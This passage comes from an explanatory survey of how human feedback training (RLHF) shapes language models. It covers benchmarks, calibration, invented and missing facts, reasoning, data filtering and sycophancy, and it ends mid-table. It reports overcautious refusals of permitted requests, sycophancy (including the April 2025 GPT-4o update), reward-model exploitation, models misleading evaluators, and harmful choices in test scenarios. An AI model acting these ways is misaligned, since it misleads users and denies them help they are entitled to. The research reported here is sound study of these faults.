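| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, passages that require counting or arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

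TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that tend to draw out common misconceptions. Imitation raised the share of truthful answers from 28 to 52 per cent, but many of these were uninformative, so the score in the table barely changed. After RLHF, nearly all the truthful answers were also informative.

An automatic grader produced these figures. Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement in human evaluations as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Bai and colleagues also found improvement on TruthfulQA, and larger models improved more. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes large gains after RLHF, although the company had not checked whether the feedback data contained questions from the test.

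This is a favourable case for human feedback. Web text repeats popular myths, so a model that predicts it will often repeat them too. Many raters already know that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, or can easily look it up. The results are much weaker evidence about questions that raters can't answer. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make a model honest.

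InstructGPT also invented fewer facts. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, such as summarizing an article, raters found made-up information in 21 per cent of InstructGPT's outputs and 41 per cent of GPT-3's. The raters came from the same team that had trained the model, but this question was narrower than which output they preferred, and they could check each output against the text.

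The model could still accept a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it attributed several theories to "some experts" before adding that no hard evidence supported them. It also declined to predict what would happen to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favor such hedging because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and that training then extended the hedging to questions with fairly obvious answers.

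InstructGPT's toxicity depended on its instructions. When told to write respectfully, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to write biased text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Feedback had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. With the respectful prompt, the imitation-only model had almost the same average toxicity score as InstructGPT, so human preferences explain little of the reduction.

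Bai and colleagues trained models specifically for harmlessness and had the opposite problem. Some of their earlier models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. Crowdworkers had tried to provoke bad behaviour and then picked the *more* harmful of two responses, which taught the reward model what to avoid. But the conversation continued from the harmful response, so the data contained few examples of handling a difficult request well, and a flat refusal was enough to earn a high score.

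### The cost to other abilities

The table also shows that RLHF without pretraining text, following the InstructGPT procedure, lowered the SQuAD score by 18 points and the translation score by 13 relative to GPT-3. Researchers call such losses an alignment tax. Some of the tax came from imitation, before any training on human preferences. Imitation alone lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8 on prompts without worked examples, though the table only gives scores for prompts that included them.

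Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning recovered most of the losses, with little effect on raters' preferences. Some losses remained, especially on prompts without examples, where the SQuAD score was still more than four points below GPT-3's.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty on their smallest model, using the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at 100 times the usual strength, the penalty did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuAD, and it greatly reduced the reward. Further training on the original corpus, most of it human writing, did preserve these abilities, so human text again corrected drift that the feedback had partly caused.

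RLHF seems to harm benchmark performance less as models get larger. Bai and colleagues tested models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, language and common sense. RLHF lowered the average score of small models, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no examples and scored about the same as before when it contained some. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, on which the large models did not improve. Bai and colleagues note that the 52-billion-parameter models had generated the answers in the feedback data, which may have put smaller models at a disadvantage.

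By GPT-4, RLHF had almost no effect on average exam scores. *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives average scores of 73.7 per cent for the base model and 74.0 per cent for the RLHF model on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. One would expect this if preference comparisons carry too little information to add much knowledge.

### Confidence

GPT-4's exam scores don't measure its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70 per cent probability, about 70 per cent of them are right. The base model was highly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, but the post-trained model was much less so.

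The formula for the ideal RLHF solution suggests how this can happen. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the base model gives answer A a probability of 60 per cent and answer B 40 per cent, and that A is right 60 per cent of the time. If the reward model always scores A one point higher, training with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds in favour of A by exp(2), or about 7.39. The probability of A rises to 92 per cent, but A is still right only 60 per cent of the time. The probabilities now reflect what earns reward as well as what is likely to be true. Concentrating probability in this way also tends to make a model's answers less varied.

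*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the base Llama 2 model was well calibrated for each wording of a question, while the chat model's answers changed more than the base model's when the researchers rephrased the question. The chat model had also been through imitation training, so the result can't isolate the effect of human preferences.

### Which part of training deserves the credit?

Most assistants go through several kinds of post-training, so it is hard to attribute improvements to any one of them. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons and a version trained only by imitation in 73 per cent. The preference stage also covered more than twice as many prompts as the imitation stage, with four to nine answers to rank for each.

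Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their study. Collecting comparisons was so expensive that they could not also collect an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries for the imitation model. That model learned instead from the posters' summaries, which were often poor. Neither study can therefore show that an hour spent comparing answers improves a model more than an hour spent writing good ones.

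Bai and colleagues provide better evidence that training on human preferences can improve models that weren't first trained to imitate human-written answers. They skipped that step, so it can't explain the gains on benchmarks and TruthfulQA. Feedback on ordinary conversation even improved models that had been specially trained to write code, presumably because they became better at following instructions.

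GPT-4's reward combined human preferences with AI feedback. An early version of the model refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, even though they are legal. To correct such errors, OpenAI had GPT-4 classify answers to safety prompts using rules that people had written, and added the results to the reward. The before-and-after comparison in *GPT-4 Technical Report* therefore measures the combined effect of human preferences and this AI feedback.

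In mathematics and code, much of the feedback now comes from automatic checks. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, explains that developers can build a preference comparison without a rater by using a correct solution to a mathematics problem as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. The same method works for instructions that a program can check. If a prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", developers can pair a poem that follows the instruction with a rejected one that doesn't. A model may improve a great deal from such data, but that improvement doesn't show how useful human approval is.

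Human judgement can also be a poor substitute for automatic checks. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on their software engineers' comparisons of code. The model told correct programs from incorrect ones 54.8 per cent of the time, on a benchmark where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The engineers had followed instructions to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmark tested only correctness. Wang and colleagues argue that human feedback remains important where no automatic check exists, as with the pace, plot and creativity of a story.

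## Which faults in training data can feedback correct?

Feedback can correct a fault in the training data if the model sometimes gives a better answer and graders can tell that it is better. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sampled many answers to factual questions from Google's base model PaLM 2-S. When they asked for the capital of Belize's Toledo District, the model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes gave Belmopan, the national capital. When they asked where Benedict is, its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the answer they were looking for, Hubbard County.

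Training on feedback only changes how likely the model is to give answers it already produces. A grader who knows Belize can keep choosing Punta Gorda, and training will make that answer more common. But none of the model's answers places Benedict in Hubbard County, so a grader can't teach the model that fact by repeatedly rejecting Texas and Louisiana.

### Style, toxicity and common falsehoods

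Poor tone, poor format and failure to follow instructions are the easiest faults to correct. Web text is often rude, rambling or badly laid out, but much of it is polite and clear, so a base model produces both kinds, and a grader can usually tell them apart in seconds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems mostly taught the model format. The model's scores rose mainly because it learned to put its answers where the automatic grader checked for them.

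Toxic text is similar, because the corpus also contains many civil ways to make the same point. Imitation can be enough to get a model to use them, as it nearly was for InstructGPT.

Correcting common falsehoods requires more of the graders, because they may believe the falsehoods themselves. Suppose the corpus leads a model to repeat a myth 70 per cent of the time and correct it the other 30 per cent. If graders' choices make the reward for the correction two points higher than the reward for the myth, training with β = 1 raises the correction's share to 76 per cent. If the graders believe the myth and favour it by the same margin, its share rises to 95 per cent. Graders' comparisons can't correct an error that the graders share, and usually make it worse.

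### Invented facts

Some falsehoods that language models produce are not in their training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that pretraining would cause models to make false statements even if every sentence in the corpus were true. Text about someone's birthday nearly always gives a date, so the model learns to give one, even if it has never seen that person's birthday or has seen it too rarely to remember.

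The proof also gives a rough minimum error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. A base model's error rate on these facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect the model to invent at least 20 per cent of the birthdays it gives.

The argument rests on an estimate by Alan Turing. If one in five birds in a birdwatcher's log is the only one of its species there, about one in five of the next birds will belong to a species not yet in the log. Facts that appear only once in a corpus likewise indicate how many facts are missing from it.

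The minimum applies to calibrated models, which base models usually are. A model can avoid it by answering "I don't know" instead of inventing facts, but it then has to write those words far more often than people do in the corpus, which makes it less like its training text.

Feedback can make a model say "I don't know" more often, because every base model gives that answer some probability. Suppose the model gives it 5 per cent of the time when asked about an obscure birthday, and a made-up date otherwise. If graders' choices give "I don't know" a reward three points higher than a wrong date, training with β = 1 raises its share to 51 per cent. The model then invents a date about half as often, though it has learned nothing about the birthday.

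Training a model to abstain is useful only if it abstains on the right questions. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is correct, which training could use to teach the model when to abstain. But a model can also learn to abstain on questions it should answer, as InstructGPT did when it declined to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin.

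### Why models still guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented details. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers teach their models to guess by tuning them to do well on such tests.

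Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95 per cent sure can expect 0.5 points from answering, and one that is 80 per cent sure can expect to lose 1 point, so the second should abstain.

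The same scoring could serve as a reward in training, but it requires a grader who knows the right answer. Raters comparing two answers about an obscure person's birthday often don't know the date, and may choose the answer that gives one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. Human feedback can therefore teach a model either to admit ignorance or to hide it, depending on what graders can check and what they are instructed to reward.

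Models still rarely signal that they are guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), they hedged 25 per cent of their wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones. These hedges were little help to a reader, because 40 per cent of unhedged answers were also wrong, compared with 64 per cent of hedged ones.

Some of the questions did not include enough information to identify the person or thing they were about. The models attempted 471 answers to such questions, and they first pointed out the gap or stated what they were assuming in only 27 of them.

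### Missing facts

Developers can't supply a missing fact through comparisons, but they can write it into the example answers used for imitation. Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of adding such facts. They classed a question as unknown if PaLM 2-S never answered it correctly in 170 attempts with varied prompts, which was true of 36 per cent of their questions. They then trained copies of the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

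The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than those it could already recall. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had picked up most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. With further training it memorised the rest, and its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on test questions that the base model had always answered correctly fell from 96 per cent at the model's peak to 56 per cent once it had memorised the whole training set. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire facts mostly in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches them to use those facts.

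The most useful examples were facts that the model sometimes got right, such as the capital of Toledo District. Training on these gave 43.6 per cent accuracy across all test questions, compared with 40.5 per cent from training on facts that the model already recalled reliably. Feedback also works on facts the model sometimes gets right, since it requires both right and wrong answers to compare.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) revise this conclusion in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the damage in newer models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts.

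They traced the loss to interference between similar names. After a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the invented names with random codes, the model could learn a million new facts while forgetting almost nothing.

This suggested penalising the model for moving away from its own output distribution at an earlier point in training, using a KL divergence like the one in RLHF. The penalty cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. So developers can add facts after pretraining without much harm, but those facts have to come from text that states them.

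Kaplan and colleagues also showed that when they updated only a model's attention layers, which control how it combines information from different parts of a text, it learned the question-and-answer format but only 1 per cent of the new facts. Feedback on style likewise changes how a model writes while leaving the facts it knows much the same.

### Thinly covered languages and subjects

If a corpus contains little text in a language, most of the model's sentences in that language will be poor, and graders can only choose the least bad. The reward model will also be weak in that language, because it usually starts as a copy of the language model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that performance in such languages improves more when a model learns them alongside related languages in pretraining than when it learns them later.

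A model also seems to need more material rather than stricter selection in subjects where it is weak. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, studied mathematically when it helps to train on a small, selected part of a dataset. In their simulations, keeping only the hardest examples helped when data was plentiful and its source was accurate. With little data, or an inaccurate source, it was better to keep everything.

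They use this to explain some puzzling results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 per cent on average when trained on 1,000 selected solutions, but 53.3 per cent when trained on the full pool of 59,000. On the hardest questions, where the base model scored 1 per cent, training on 1,000 solutions raised the score to 28 per cent and training on a million raised it to 65 per cent. The solutions came from different collections, so quantity was not the only difference, but the pattern fits the idea that selection works best for tasks a model can nearly do already.

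### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

Skills are harder to classify than facts, because a model might combine steps it already knows into a method it has never used. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces such methods or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on math and coding problems. A program checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 measures how many of the problems a model can solve at all within 256 attempts.

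Pass@1 and pass@256 can change in opposite directions. Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After training, it solves 60 of them 80 per cent of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen from 2 to 48 per cent, but its pass@256 has fallen from 99 to 60 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in every family of models they tested. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. As one training run progressed, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

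A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning for the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25, the reasoning was valid in at least one attempt. The code benchmarks showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

A KL penalty did not prevent the loss of range. With a weak penalty, the model's first-attempt accuracy was about the same as without one, but its pass@128 was much lower.

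Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@k at every value of k. Those solutions contained methods that the weaker model lacked, which a reward of 0 or 1 cannot supply. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that distillation now produces better example answers than most human writers can provide at scale. People are still essential for problems at the limit of what models can do and for establishing which answers are right.

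Replies to Yue and colleagues have found cases where training did extend a model's range. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested models on logic puzzles that are probably rarer in pretraining text than mathematics or code. Training raised pass@k on these puzzles for models of both 7 and 32 billion parameters. On AIME, the smaller base model overtook its trained version as k grew, but the larger one did not. The paper also warns that pass@k depends heavily on how answers are sampled.

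Longer training can also improve accuracy. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a model appeared to have stopped improving, but another 2,000 training steps raised its accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. Correct answers counted in any format, so the model was solving more problems, not just presenting its answers better.

But a separate test in the same work supports Yue and colleagues. It examined 29 GSM8K problems for which a small model's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Even a single random attempt succeeded 24 per cent of the time, so the model did not need many attempts to solve these problems.

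*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason ordinary training might stop at this limit. The problems that require a new method are the ones the model never solves, so training has no success to reinforce. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model past the limit.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far this mechanism can go. Reinforcement learning makes rare successes common, and a model that succeeds more often on one kind of problem may start to have rare successes on harder ones. Yue and colleagues showed that the training methods they tested mostly didn't reach those harder problems, but they left open whether much more reinforcement learning would.

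### What carries over to human feedback

All of these experiments used automatic checks, which are accurate and cost almost nothing to repeat. Human feedback also needs some success to reinforce, but when a program would mark every attempt wrong, a rater can still say which of two came closer. By rewarding partial progress, raters could lead a model towards an answer it would never have reached in one step.

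Human raters can reward progress only if they recognise it, which is difficult in a long proof or program. Longer training is also less likely to help with human feedback than with automatic checks. A model can train for thousands of steps against a reliable check, but in long training against a reward model it tends to learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as Stiennon and colleagues saw with summaries. Human feedback is therefore probably a weaker source of new ability than automatic checks, where such checks exist.

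### Does feedback remove a fault or cover it?

A model that has stopped producing bad text may still be able to produce it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions by examining the layer that turns a model's internal state into next-token probabilities. Groups of undesirable words that stood out in this layer of the base models were still there after RLHF. The paper cites a finding that reinforcement learning changes only 5 to 30 per cent of a model's parameters, which may explain why these groups remain. Further training or a clever prompt might bring the fault back, though a trace in the parameters doesn't prove that it will return.

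One alternative is to apply people's preferences during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small models on 3.3 billion tokens of text. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The models learned from both kinds of sentence, but the researchers started with the "good" marker when generating text.

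Ordinary pretraining gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and pretraining on marked text reduced it to 0.0011. Models that trained first on unmarked text and then on 1.6 billion tokens of marked text remained more toxic, so marking good and bad text from the start worked better than correcting the model later. However, the models had only 124 million parameters, and a classifier, rather than human readers, scored the text.

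Marking keeps the bad text in the corpus, which is useful if the model should be able to recognise it. If the knowledge itself is the problem, developers can remove the text that contains it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents, and they trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models did poorly on questions about the dangerous material but showed no loss in general abilities.

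O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. Earlier researchers had usually needed only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, failed quickly even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles.

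The experiment shows the difference between a model that lacks knowledge and one that has learned not to use it. It doesn't measure how easily RLHF can be undone, because the safeguard was not human feedback. Filtering also has a limit, since the filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage with the relevant facts.

### Does pretraining text about AI still matter after post-training?

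Much of what people write about AI describes machines that deceive or turn against their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on this text makes it behave that way. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI, then gave them thousands of scenarios with a choice between a safe action and a harmful one.

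The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31 per cent. Keeping that discussion but adding stories and articles about AI systems that behave well lowered it to 9 per cent. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text and were written by other models, so in this case machine-written text reduced a fault that came largely from human writing.

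All four models then had the same post-training, which included imitation and 270,000 preference comparisons. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. The preference data covered toxic or dangerous requests more than deception by an AI system, which may be why it had so little effect here. A model trained on extra stories about *badly* behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training, so copying alone does not explain the effect.

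In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging result. Researchers trained versions of a larger model, similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini, on some of the same documents between pretraining and post-training. They then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the model trained on documents about good AI still differed slightly from the one trained on documents about bad AI. In more realistic conversations the two behaved about equally well overall, and in tests where the models carried out tasks, neither differed from a model trained without the extra documents.

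When a model sees particular documents in training may matter. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short comments to about 10 per cent of their pretraining documents. In these comments, an imagined assistant reflects on the text according to a set of written principles. Some models saw the comments throughout pretraining and others only near the end, and all had the same post-training. The models that saw them throughout followed the principles better and made safer choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Their lead on the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model with five times as much training text. However, adding the comments near the end was enough for resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

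Minder and colleagues used only imitation in post-training, and Tice and colleagues added preference comparisons. OpenAI used much heavier reinforcement learning but added its documents late. None of them combined early documents with heavy reinforcement learning, so it remains unclear whether values learned from the start of pretraining would survive the training that leading models now receive.

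### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Can feedback repair it? | Why | What works better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tone or format, ignoring instructions | Yes | The model can already do better, and graders see the difference at once | Feedback is well suited, along with good example answers |
| Toxic text | Mostly, in ordinary use | Civil alternatives are common, but the model may keep the ability to produce toxic text | Marking good and bad text during pretraining |
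| Common falsehoods | Yes, if graders know the truth | The corpus contains both the myth and its correction | Graders who check facts |
| Errors that graders share | No, and it may make them worse | Graders choose the wrong answer | Independent checks |
| Invented facts | Partly | The model can learn to say "I don't know", but many tests reward guessing | Scoring that makes a wrong answer cost more than no answer |
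| Missing facts | No | The right answer never appears among the choices | Text that states the fact, with a penalty to limit forgetting |
| Thinly covered languages and subjects | Very little | Nearly all the choices are poor | More text in pretraining, or solutions from a stronger model |
| Weak reasoning | Partly | Training makes rare successes common, but needs some success to begin with | Automatic checks, a planned sequence of problems, distillation |
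| Dangerous knowledge | It can hide it | The model learns not to use what it still knows | Filtering the corpus before pretraining |
| Bad examples of AI behaviour | Partly | Their influence can survive light post-training | Good examples in pretraining, though these may not survive heavy reinforcement learning |

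## What happens when human judges are wrong?

If raters favour the same kind of wrong answer often enough, RLHF can train the model to give that kind of answer habitually. Suppose raters give an answer one point for being correct and 1.5 points for sounding confident. A wrong but confident answer then scores half a point more than a right but hesitant one, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will choose it 62 per cent of the time. The reward model learns the same preference and applies it to subjects that no rater has judged. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the confident one by exp(5), or about 148, so the trained model gives the wrong answer 99 per cent of the time.

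### Careless errors and shared ones

Many rating errors are random, and these do less harm than consistent ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges some pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. Suppose careful raters prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of one point between their reward scores. If one judgement in five is a coin flip, A's share falls to 68 per cent and the estimated gap to 0.78. A still leads, so with enough comparisons the reward model will rank the two correctly. Liu and colleagues cite research that found noise rates above 20 per cent in many preference datasets, so developers may need many extra comparisons to make up for carelessness.

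Extra comparisons don't help when raters share a bias. In the first example, they would only measure the 62 per cent more precisely.

Agreement between raters does not show that they are right, because people with the same bias also agree. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked students with programming experience to judge whether programs were correct. Different students' ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with whether the program worked (0.49). Passing the two easiest tests, a crude check, also predicted the ratings better than correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59.

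### Confidence mistaken for accuracy

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. The researchers told five language models to write either cautiously or assertively, then asked crowdworkers to look for errors in the outputs without showing them these instructions. The researchers then checked a sample of the outputs themselves. The table leaves out cases where a model refused to answer.

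| Style of output | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in the assertive outputs about twice as often as in the cautious ones. Crowdworkers found errors in the assertive outputs less than a third as often as in the cautious ones, even though they were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' own counts may be biased, because they knew what they were testing.

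Crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also seemed to affect how factual they judged it to be. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also tended to mark it as less factual, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false.

A separate group gave each output an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered this score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. More assertive outputs got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though better answers may also have sounded more assertive. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to reward confidence more reliably than accuracy.

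### Agreeing with the user

Raters can also favour sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

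Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons to see whether human feedback was responsible for models' tendency to agree with users. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and used these to predict the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also favored more truthful answers.

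As reinforcement learning progressed, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers sampled several answers from a related model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and imitation probably contribute to it.

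Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguishing sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right, which earlier measures often failed to do. They used an AI grader to judge whether a user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. They then took the share of comparisons in which raters chose the answer that agreed more and subtracted the share in which they chose the one that agreed less.

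| | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is for agreement with users who are right. It also depends heavily on who is judging. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts, the preference was especially strong when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. It was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low. The raters for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries, slightly preferred answers that challenged users who were wrong about such matters.

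Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the preferred answers in four datasets were more sycophantic on social matters. The differences were again small, but training can greatly magnify a small preference. If raters choose the flattering answer 52 per cent of the time, the gap in reward is only 0.08 points. At Llama 2's β of 0.01, the ideal solution would still multiply that answer's odds by nearly 3,000, although real training stops well before that.

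Not all sycophancy comes from feedback. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without any further training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy involved ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

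OpenAI published the first of its two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In that explanation, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an "early assessment"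 and gave no results separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before the release, the new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

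The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good.

The update had made GPT-4o more responsive to human judgement, which is sense (b) of "anchored". But that judgement was a user's immediate reaction to a single answer, and it conflicted with what OpenAI and many users wanted from the model overall.

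### Wrong answers that persuade

People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but they may never notice a wrong answer with a convincing argument behind it. Wen and colleagues used two seven-billion-parameter models to test whether RLHF makes such answers more common.

One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

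For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one on human judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which was close to how the students checked the programs.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, specialised reward model | Programs |
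|---|---|---|---|
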